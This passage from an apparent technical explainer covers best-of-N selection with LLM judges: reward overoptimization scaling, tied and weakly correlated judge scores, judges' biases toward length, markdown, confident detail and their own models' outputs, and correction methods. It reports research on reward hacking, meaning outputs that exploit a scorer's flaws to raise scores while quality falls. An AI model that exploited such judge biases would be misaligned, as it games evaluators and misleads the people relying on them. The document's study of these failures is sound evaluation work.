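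They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the winners with ordinary outputs, and for best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so each further increase takes many more candidates. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in true score follows

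R = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the decline counteracts that rise. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The fall is slow relative to the number of candidates, n. If quality peaks at n = 16, the formula puts the return to the starting level at about n = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

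Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the quality of the outputs they selected declined less. More training data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper found no explicit law for the amount of data. A larger generator gained less from selection because its ordinary outputs were already better, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence as with a smaller generator.

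Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, a reward model can learn to keep raising the score as answers get longer, and selection will then pick answers that are far longer than is useful.

Some scorers may not produce a peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for continuous scores, true quality under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. They call this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking (the usual name for a rising score with falling quality), but it also allows quality to improve steadily.

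The numbers from 2022 do not apply to an LLM judge. A reward model learns its criteria from training pairs, whereas a prompted judge gets them from its prompt and can also use a reference answer. A reward model's score is continuous and has no fixed upper limit, so one anomalous output can score far above the rest. A prompted judge usually picks from a short scale such as 1 to 10, which limits the size of any error and so rules out the heavy-tailed mechanism in its strict form. However, many outputs can tie for the top score, and the quality of the selected output then depends on how many of them are good.

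The few direct tests of prompted judges give conflicting results on whether quality falls as the number of candidates grows. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two open models acting as judges picked the best of up to 40 answers to open-ended questions. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. However, the winners were graded by another language model from the same family as one of the judges, so mistakes common to both would count as gains. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, error was lowest at an intermediate number of samples. The system in that test favoured answers with higher scores but did not always take the top one.

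### Picking the best of four with a prompted judge

At small N, the first problem is simply that the judge may hardly be able to tell the candidates apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four answers to each, all from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

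The answers GPT-5 picked captured only 21% of the possible gain, even though the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47 across all the answers, which many teams would consider good enough. On this scale, 0% is the average quality of a random pick and 100% is the average quality from always picking the best answer. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

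The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes a judge's ability to tell simple tickets from hopeless ones with its ability to tell good drafts from poor ones for the same ticket. Every draft is good for some of the retailer's simple tickets, and every draft is poor for some hopeless ones. A judge that gave all the drafts for a ticket the same score, high for simple tickets and low for hopeless ones, would correlate well with true quality overall but be useless for choosing a draft. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

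Best-of-N depends on the within-prompt correlation, which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt and was 0.27. In the normal model above, the share of the possible gain captured equals this correlation, and this is roughly true here. Landesberg ran five more judges on 500 of the prompts, and each captured a share within 6 percentage points of its correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2, and the shares ranged from 19% to 69%.

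Ties are part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal scores. The top score was almost always shared, and the choice among the tied answers was random. In a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five separate scores for each answer cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%. But it raised the share of correct picks only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking ties does not by itself improve the choice much.

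Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked better. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, with the judge choosing the better answer in each. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21% to 61%. When the scores had tied but one answer was better according to the reference, the direct comparison nearly always picked one, and 78.5% of those picks were right. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not show. The 61% somewhat overstates the benefit, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to spot.

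The improvement disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared every pair. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% of the gain with scores and 12% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 80% and 69%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the scores. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 80% is so far from the 21% in the main test that the two sets of prompts can hardly be comparable. Even so, the results suggest that an improvement with two candidates may not carry over to four.

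More candidates also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick the one verified piece of work from several flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a judge that is right in 90% of pairs will rank the good candidate above all five flawed ones only 59% of the time if its mistakes are independent.

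Most of Landesberg's candidates came from different models or instructions, which should make them easier to tell apart than repeated samples from one generator. The one test that used repeated samples is the closest to what the retailer would run, but it covered 24 prompts, which is too few to rely on. In that test, the overall correlation was 0.70, and GPT-4.1-mini captured 2% of the possible gain.

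### Tuning N, softening the choice and penalizing unfamiliar outputs

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested best-of-N on GSM8K with up to 512 candidates from a small Llama model. As N increased, accuracy rose and then fell with all three trained reward models they plotted. With the best one, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at N = 512.

Their remedy is a form of pessimism, which means lowering the score of any output the scorer has little basis for judging. They trained a small second network, using only GSM8K, to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. The table shows peak accuracy followed by accuracy at N = 512.

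| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the reward model | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

At N = 512 on GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. Stopping at the best N would have recovered 7.8 of those points without the penalty. On the two harder benchmarks, the reward model did more harm than good, since choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked better than any method that used it.

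Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong, and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. An answer in an unusual format looks unfamiliar even if its reasoning is sound.

Training the small network requires prompts, the generator's own answers, and access to the scorer's internal activations, but no human labels. A developer who calls a commercial LLM judge over the internet does not have access to those activations.

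Theorists disagree about how much best-of-N needs fixing. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that it can be optimal with a well-chosen N, but only under a strict condition on how rare good outputs are, and that it gets worse once N passes a critical point. They also prove a worst-case limit that no selection method can beat. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the judge's typical error on ordinary outputs is 0.1, and methods are compared with a system that produces only the generator's best 1% of outputs. Any method can then fall short of that system by 0.25, however many candidates it draws, because the judge's errors can be concentrated in the rare outputs that selection is looking for.

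Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly the system can favour rare outputs with high scores, and its performance provably does not degrade as N grows. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike. They also note that it struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-tuned N.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier result depends on what one measures. Huang and colleagues measured average quality and assumed that the judge's scores are close to the true values. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and people usually evaluate chatbots by win rate, which is how often one answer beats another. Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal. A large N can still make it worse, and Sriraman and Block propose a simpler variant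 that avoids this. For a retailer, average quality may be the better measure, because a win rate counts a disastrous reply and a slightly weaker one as the same loss.

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure chooses N using a one-time sample of outputs that have both the judge's score and a true score. Each output has a fractional rank u by the judge's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N gives each output a weight proportional to u<sup>N−1</sup>, so one sample is enough to estimate quality at every N. HedgeTune then finds the N where estimated quality peaks.

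However, the estimate relies on very few outputs. With N = 16, the top 10% of scores carry 81% of the weight. With N = 100, the top 1% carry 63%, which is only ten outputs in a sample of 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge could supply the true scores when the scorer is a reward model that takes little compute to run. If the scorer is itself an LLM judge, the true scores have to come from a better source.

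HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e<sup>λ × score</sup>. A λ of zero gives a random pick, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. Soft best-of-N gives up some of the benefit of good scores so that a single overrated output does not determine the result. In a simulation where the scorer was wrong only about its top 5% of outputs, a tuned λ raised true quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. With trained reward models, it reached the peak quality without the later decline. When the scorer was always at odds with true quality, the best λ was zero, a random pick.

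*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softening on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. Softening helped less there, and the reported benefit was modest. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

The simplest remedy is to correct for a specific, known error. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of adding a penalty to the score, some with theoretical guarantees. The one that did better than the earlier methods adjusted the score for the length of the answer.

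## Length and style preferences under selection

Adjusting the score for length helps only if the judge favours long answers. Some judges do, others penalize padding, and a judge's preference can reverse when the developer rewrites its prompt. Selection can amplify a preference too weak to notice in single verdicts until it visibly changes the answers customers receive.

### How selection magnifies a mild preference

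Suppose the retailer's drafts for one ticket vary in length with a standard deviation of 150 words, and length and score have a correlation of r = 0.3 across those drafts. Length then accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. A draft that scores one standard deviation above average is on average 0.3 standard deviations, or 45 words, longer than a typical draft. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner is about 0.3 × 150 × 1.766 = 79 words longer. In general,

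expected extra length = r × (standard deviation of length) × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner is 46 words longer with 4 candidates, 113 with 100 and 146 with 1,000. The formula works for anything one can count, such as headings or exclamation marks.

It assumes a linear relationship between length and score. If the judge scores longer drafts higher only up to a point, the growth stops there. Tied scores also weaken the effect, and r must be the within-prompt correlation.

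A pass/fail loop also shifts the output, but the shift doesn't grow with the attempt limit. If 40% of drafts for a ticket contain a bulleted list, and the judge accepts 80% of those and 60% of the rest, 47% of accepted drafts contain a list, whether the limit is two attempts or twenty.

Direct measurements of this effect across values of N are rare. The clearest comes from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), which used trained reward models, not prompted judges. A Llama model generated N answers to each prompt, and each of four reward models selected the one it scored highest. For all four, the share of selected answers with bold text or lists rose with N. With a reward model deliberately biased towards both features, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. By the formula, a correlation of about 0.1 would be enough to produce shifts this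 large with 16 candidates.

For prompted judges, the amplification is mostly an inference from this arithmetic and from tests on pairs of answers.

### Separating length from completeness

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted a reward model's scores for 4,000 outputs and found a strong correlation with length. Such a correlation does not show that a judge rewards length itself, because a longer answer may also cover more of the question. Researchers therefore build pairs of answers in which they control what the extra words contribute.

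*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judges on padded and truncated answers. A model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so a judge that prefers the padded versions is rewarding length. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers by about 60%, removing content, so a judge that prefers the full versions is rewarding completeness, as it should. The padding score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. In the detailed prompt, Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and marks on several criteria, and ran that prompt with the answers in both orders.

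| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, detailed prompt | Preferred the complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, the Llama and Gemini judges favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was near neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter answers. With the detailed prompt, all five favoured the longer answer. A developer who adds a rubric to make the judge more careful may therefore also increase its bias towards longer answers.

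The differences between the families are uncertain because, with 50 pairs, chance alone could move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction. Claude's −0.12 is therefore weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be expanded also came out shorter than the original. Soumik corrected for this by using word counts to identify the longer answer, but in those pairs the longer answer was the original, so a vote for it doesn't show a preference for padding.

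*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length preference in 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, on the ordinary answers in MT-bench. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. If r within a ticket were that low, picking the best of 16 would add only about three words.

The two results are compatible. MT-bench answers come from different models and differ a lot in quality, so length rarely has much influence on the verdict. The answers in a padded pair differ in little besides length, so a slight length preference can decide the verdict. Llama 3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.001 on MT-bench and the highest padding score in the other test. Drafts from a single generator probably fall in between. Norman and colleagues used one judge prompt and one measure of length preference, and they caution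 against concluding that the problem has gone away.

Newer judges seem to dislike padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They padded one of the two answers and told the judges to ignore length. All five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the clearer answer 10 to 19 percentage points less often when it was padded. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose either answer more often when it was padded.

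The earlier benchmark that supplied their data padded only the worse answer. The 2026 judges look unbiased on that test because they seldom chose the worse answer even without padding, so padding could hardly reduce its votes further. A test that pads only one answer can therefore miss a bias completely.

Whether a judge prefers longer or shorter replies has to be measured with the same prompt it will use in practice. If the retailer's judge already penalizes padding, deducting points for length would penalize padding twice, and the resulting scores might start to favour incomplete replies.

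Researchers can also control for length by keeping only pairs of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) used an LLM judge to compare outputs that two reward models had picked by best-of-n. The judge preferred the picks of the model that had extra training to make its scores more consistent. Among pairs within three tokens of each other in length, the judge still preferred that model's picks 57 to 58% of the time. Matching discards most of the data, here leaving 100 to 250 pairs per setting.

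### Headings, citations and tone

Formatting had a larger effect than padding in Soumik's tests. Each judge compared a plain prose version of the same content with one in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text, and saw the pair in both orders. The preference for markdown, measured like the padding score, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, where Claude was neutral and GPT-4o preferred prose. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced Claude's preference to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to +0.60.

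LLM judges used to favour answers with citations but now seem to mark them down. Lukassen and colleagues attached an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one of two answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it carried a citation. The 2026 LLM judges chose the better answer 32 to 39 percentage points less often when it carried one. This may be good judgement, since some of the citations were absurd. For example, one answer about a bird leaving its nest came with a quotation on the subject attributed to Nelson Mandela. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to mark down cited answers.

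Emotional tone had the largest effect. A model rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer was rewritten this way, its share of the verdicts from the 2026 LLM judges fell by 55 to 77 percentage points. The rewrites were crude (one angry answer included the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?") and may also have made the answers less clear. The results do not show how a judge would treat a milder tone, such as a slightly apologetic reply about a lost parcel.

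The same researchers also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. A stylistic change reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude citations and emotional tone on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts. Comparisons between drafts from one generator are often close, so style probably decides more of them than it does comparisons between answers of very different quality.

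A feature can also move the probability without reversing the verdict. In several of the tests, the probability moved by more than 0.10 without reversing the verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts for the median model. A count of reversed verdicts misses these shifts, but they can change the winner when best-of-N ranks drafts by score.

### Answers that look more informative

Drafts often sound confident because they include specific details. One of the retailer's drafts might say that the driver left the parcel with a neighbour at 2:15, while another might say that the tracking record doesn't show where it went. The first looks more helpful, even though the second is better if nobody knows where the parcel is.

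In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied this preference, which they call informativeness bias, in judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. The bias is the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred that answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the other one.

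As a judge, GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of the first group but only 26.3% of the second, where the more informative answer was wrong, which is worse than chance. The judges often gave the correct answer when asked the question directly, so a lack of visual ability does not explain all of these mistakes. They made little use of the image while judging, and removing it changed overall accuracy by less than five points.

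The researchers then kept only pairs of similar length, which reduced the gap to between 26 and 45.5 points, depending on the judge and benchmark. Correcting for length would therefore leave much of the problem in place. Part of the gap may come from a sensible default of favoring the more informative answer when the judge cannot identify the true one, since people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs on one benchmark. Selection makes that default riskier, as it did with the invented policy clause.

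In Zou and colleagues' remedy, the judge corrects both candidates against the image, merges the corrections into a reference answer, and compares the candidates with it. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. When the more informative answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, so GPT-4o still chose the wrong answer more often than not. The extra step roughly doubled the running time in a test with another model.

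### Finding preferences that nobody thought to test

All these tests start with a suspect feature, but best-of-N favours any feature that raises the score, whether or not anyone has identified it. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unknown biases.

One method for finding a judge's biases starts with seven known ones. A larger teacher model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases, and the judge under test compares the pair. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice and then explain the faulty reasoning further. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates. To test a proposed bias, the teacher adds the corresponding feature to the worse answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct verdicts. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list, and the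 cycle repeats up to four times.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. The new biases, which included preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source's exact wording, raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. Within one model family, the number of biases fell from 48 at 1.5 billion parameters to 27 at 7 billion and 19 at 14 billion.

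The counts are probably too high, because any rise in the error rate was enough to confirm a bias, and some rises will be due to chance. But a developer could still use the list to check whether the listed features become more common among selected drafts.

Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which four of five strong models did no better than random guessing. The pairs in it came from a deliberate search for failures, so this result is weak evidence about error rates on ordinary drafts.

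### Correcting for length and style

Leaderboards usually correct for length after the judging. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's, and developers could raise a model's win rate by making it write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The benchmark then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

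Suppose a model's answers are 200 words longer than the baseline's and win 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. If, in the regression, each extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log-odds, correcting for length subtracts 0.4 and leaves a win rate of about 50%. RainbowPO reports that the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.93 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with an LLM judge, builds the correction into its ranking. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every contestant a strength and predicts each result from the difference between two strengths. With a term for length it becomes

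log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (relative difference in length).

Estimating a model's strength jointly with the benefit of writing more separates the two. Style control on public leaderboards extends this approach with terms for formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.

The regression can only be fitted to the lengths in its data. If one model always writes 500 words and the baseline always writes 200, no data show how that model would do at 200. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that a reliable estimate needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The correction is also incomplete in practice. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length. Null responses,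 which contain no answer, can also get high win rates despite length control.

These methods correct averages over many comparisons, but a system that selects drafts needs to correct each score. The simplest correction is to estimate how many points the judge adds per extra word and subtract them. With r = 0.3, a standard deviation of 150 words and scores with a standard deviation of one point, the deduction is 0.2 points per 100 words. Under the formula's assumptions, the winning draft is then no longer than the average one.

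### Features that readers also like

Readers want some of these features too. Headings make technical instructions easier to follow, and a complete reply is often longer than an incomplete one. The deduction above removes the credit a longer draft gets for answering the whole question as well as the credit it gets for padding. A regression cannot separate these two effects of length unless it includes a measure of completeness.

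To check this for formatting, Soumik and one other person chose between the markdown and prose versions in 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73 to 97% for four of the five judges. Two people are too few to settle what readers want, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But if their choices are at all typical, people have a mild preference for markdown that most of these judges exaggerate. The better format also depends on the setting, since a customer's email program that does not display markdown would show bold text as words surrounded by asterisks.

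The retailer can estimate the exaggeration by having staff rate a sample of drafts, several for each ticket, and measuring how length correlates with their ratings and with the judge's scores. If the correlation is 0.1 for staff and 0.3 for the judge, picking the best of 16 drafts would lengthen the reply by about 26 words using staff ratings and 79 using the judge's scores. A correction should aim to remove only the 53-word excess.

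## Judges that favour their own model's outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate outputs of its own model, or of related models, higher than their quality warrants. A judge that prefers its own model's answer is not necessarily biased, because that answer may be better. Many loops use one model as both generator and judge, which exposes them to self-preference. This bias is harder to remove than a bias toward length or headings, because a developer can count words and headings and correct for them.

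### Three possible causes

A judge might favour its own text because it recognises it as its own. It might favour any text to which its model assigns high probability, which includes most of what the model writes. The preference might also come from the model's ability. A model that solves a problem correctly usually also judges answers to it correctly, and the misconception behind a wrong answer can make that answer look right when the same model grades it.

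| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Keep the text but change the stated author, or train the judge to recognise its own text | The preference follows the label, or grows with recognition |
| Familiarity | Compare texts that the judge's model finds equally probable | The preference disappears |
| Ability | Use tasks with known answers, and replace the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer | The judge favours the replacement just as strongly |

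In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked which one it had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models also favoured their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings of quality, but they could detect bias by adding up the judges' preferences. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance, the total is 130%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

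Training on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's accuracy at recognising their own outputs above 90%, and self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition across the trained models. Swapping the author labels reversed the preference of both GPT models on one set of articles, but made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues treat these results as evidence, but not proof, that self-recognition causes self-preference.

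*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that judges favour their own outputs because the text is familiar to them. It measures familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Nearly all the judges rated low-perplexity answers higher than people did, even when they had written neither answer in the pair. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity, so it would favour them even without recognising them as its own.

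Familiarity does not seem to fully explain why judges favour their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were similarly familiar, as measured by perplexity, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge favours itself. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. On programming tasks, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

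### How much of the preference is deserved

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models each compare their own answers with those of the same seven other models, using maths, general-knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, it was right 97% of the time on maths. For the strongest judges, the figure was 81 to 89% on general knowledge and programming.

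Most of the preference was therefore deserved. But Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on general knowledge when that answer was the wrong one. This is compatible with the 97% because a strong model is seldom wrong in these cases. For example, if its answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 cases, and it picks that answer every time it is correct and 86% of the time it is wrong, about 96% of its picks in its own favour are correct.

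An acceptance check is meant to stop wrong drafts, so the 86% is the more worrying figure. But it does not show that the judge favours the answer because its own model wrote it, since a model that cannot solve a problem might accept another model's wrong answer just as easily.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much a judge supported its own inferior answer over a better one, and how much it supported another model's inferior answer over the same better one. They counted only the difference as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, that difference was about a tenth of what the usual measurement would have reported. On news summaries like those in the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less than other models' inferior summaries.

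Some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B supported its own wrong answers 19 points more than other models' wrong answers, and for Llama 3.3-70B the gap was 23 points. These figures come from only 50 and 58 questions.

An invented refund rule reaches the customer whether the judge favours the draft's wording or treats the rule as real, but the retailer's remedy depends on the cause. Rewording the draft might remove a preference for the wording. If the judge treats the rule as real, the retailer needs a judge that can identify it as false or one with the refund policy in its prompt.

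### Judges that taught the generator

A generator can inherit a judge's habits even when the two are different models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained each small "student" model on 30,000 answers written by a larger "teacher" model, then had the teachers judge the students' answers.

The leakage score measures how much more favourably a teacher model judges its own student than another teacher does. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of this excess across the two teacher-student pairs. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers and Mistral as the student, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data.

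| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The judge's outputs trained that model | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two teachers. That could mean neither judge was biased, or that both had the same preferences, since the score only detects a difference between them.

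Recognition is unlikely to explain the bias, because the judges did no better than chance at identifying their students' answers. A small trained classifier, however, told the students apart with 82% accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the effect. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths.

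A retailer trying to save money could easily create this problem by training a small open model on replies from a large commercial one, then using the commercial model as the judge. Although the two models have different names and come from different companies, the small model has been trained to write like the judge.

### Self-preference in the models of 2026

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) put 620 questions from practising physicians to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. To control for answer quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

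All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. Naming the model that wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names does not prevent it. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is still unclear whether the judges ranked their own answers more accurately than their peers did.

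Results vary more in other studies. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own outputs in Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of outputs of equal quality, and eight favoured their own model while nine marked it down, according to the literature review in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). Labels can also matter more than they did for the medical judges. Żatuchin reports that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that the label alone changed an answer's score when it identified the answer as the judge's own.

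### A bonus for every draft

Most of these experiments compare a model's answers with those of other models. In a retry loop, one model generates every candidate. If the judge is that same model and favours its own outputs by a constant amount, every candidate's score rises equally. The ranking stays the same, but a pass/fail check becomes easier to pass.

Suppose the retailer's judge scores drafts from 0 to 100 and passes those above 50. On one ticket, 30% of drafts are correct. Correct drafts score 60 on average and wrong ones 40, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The judge accepts 84% of correct drafts and 16% of wrong ones. If it adds 10 points to drafts from its own model, it accepts 98% of that model's correct drafts and 50% of its wrong ones.

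In another hypothetical case, there is no bonus, but a tenth of all drafts contain a mistake that the generator and the judge share, such as a refund deadline that both models get wrong. The judge scores these drafts as if they were correct.

| | Success rate, retrying without limit | Success rate, best-of-N with very large N |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 69% | near 100% |
| 10-point bonus for every draft | 46% | near 100% |
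| Convincing mistake in a tenth of drafts | 58% | 75% |

The bonus does more damage to the pass/fail check, but the retailer can cancel it by raising the pass mark to 60. When the mistake is convincing, no pass mark can lift success above 75%, and adding candidates does not help, because at any high score there is one draft with the mistake for every three correct ones.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, provides direct evidence that some judges are more lenient towards their own model family. Its judges labelled responses acceptable or unacceptable. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to reject responses from their own families.

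A judge can rank its own answers higher than other judges do and still score them lower. In the medical test, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This can happen when a judge gives every answer a low score. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did. With the same pass mark, Terra would therefore be a stricter check on its own drafts than the average outside judge, and Flash would be a more lenient one.

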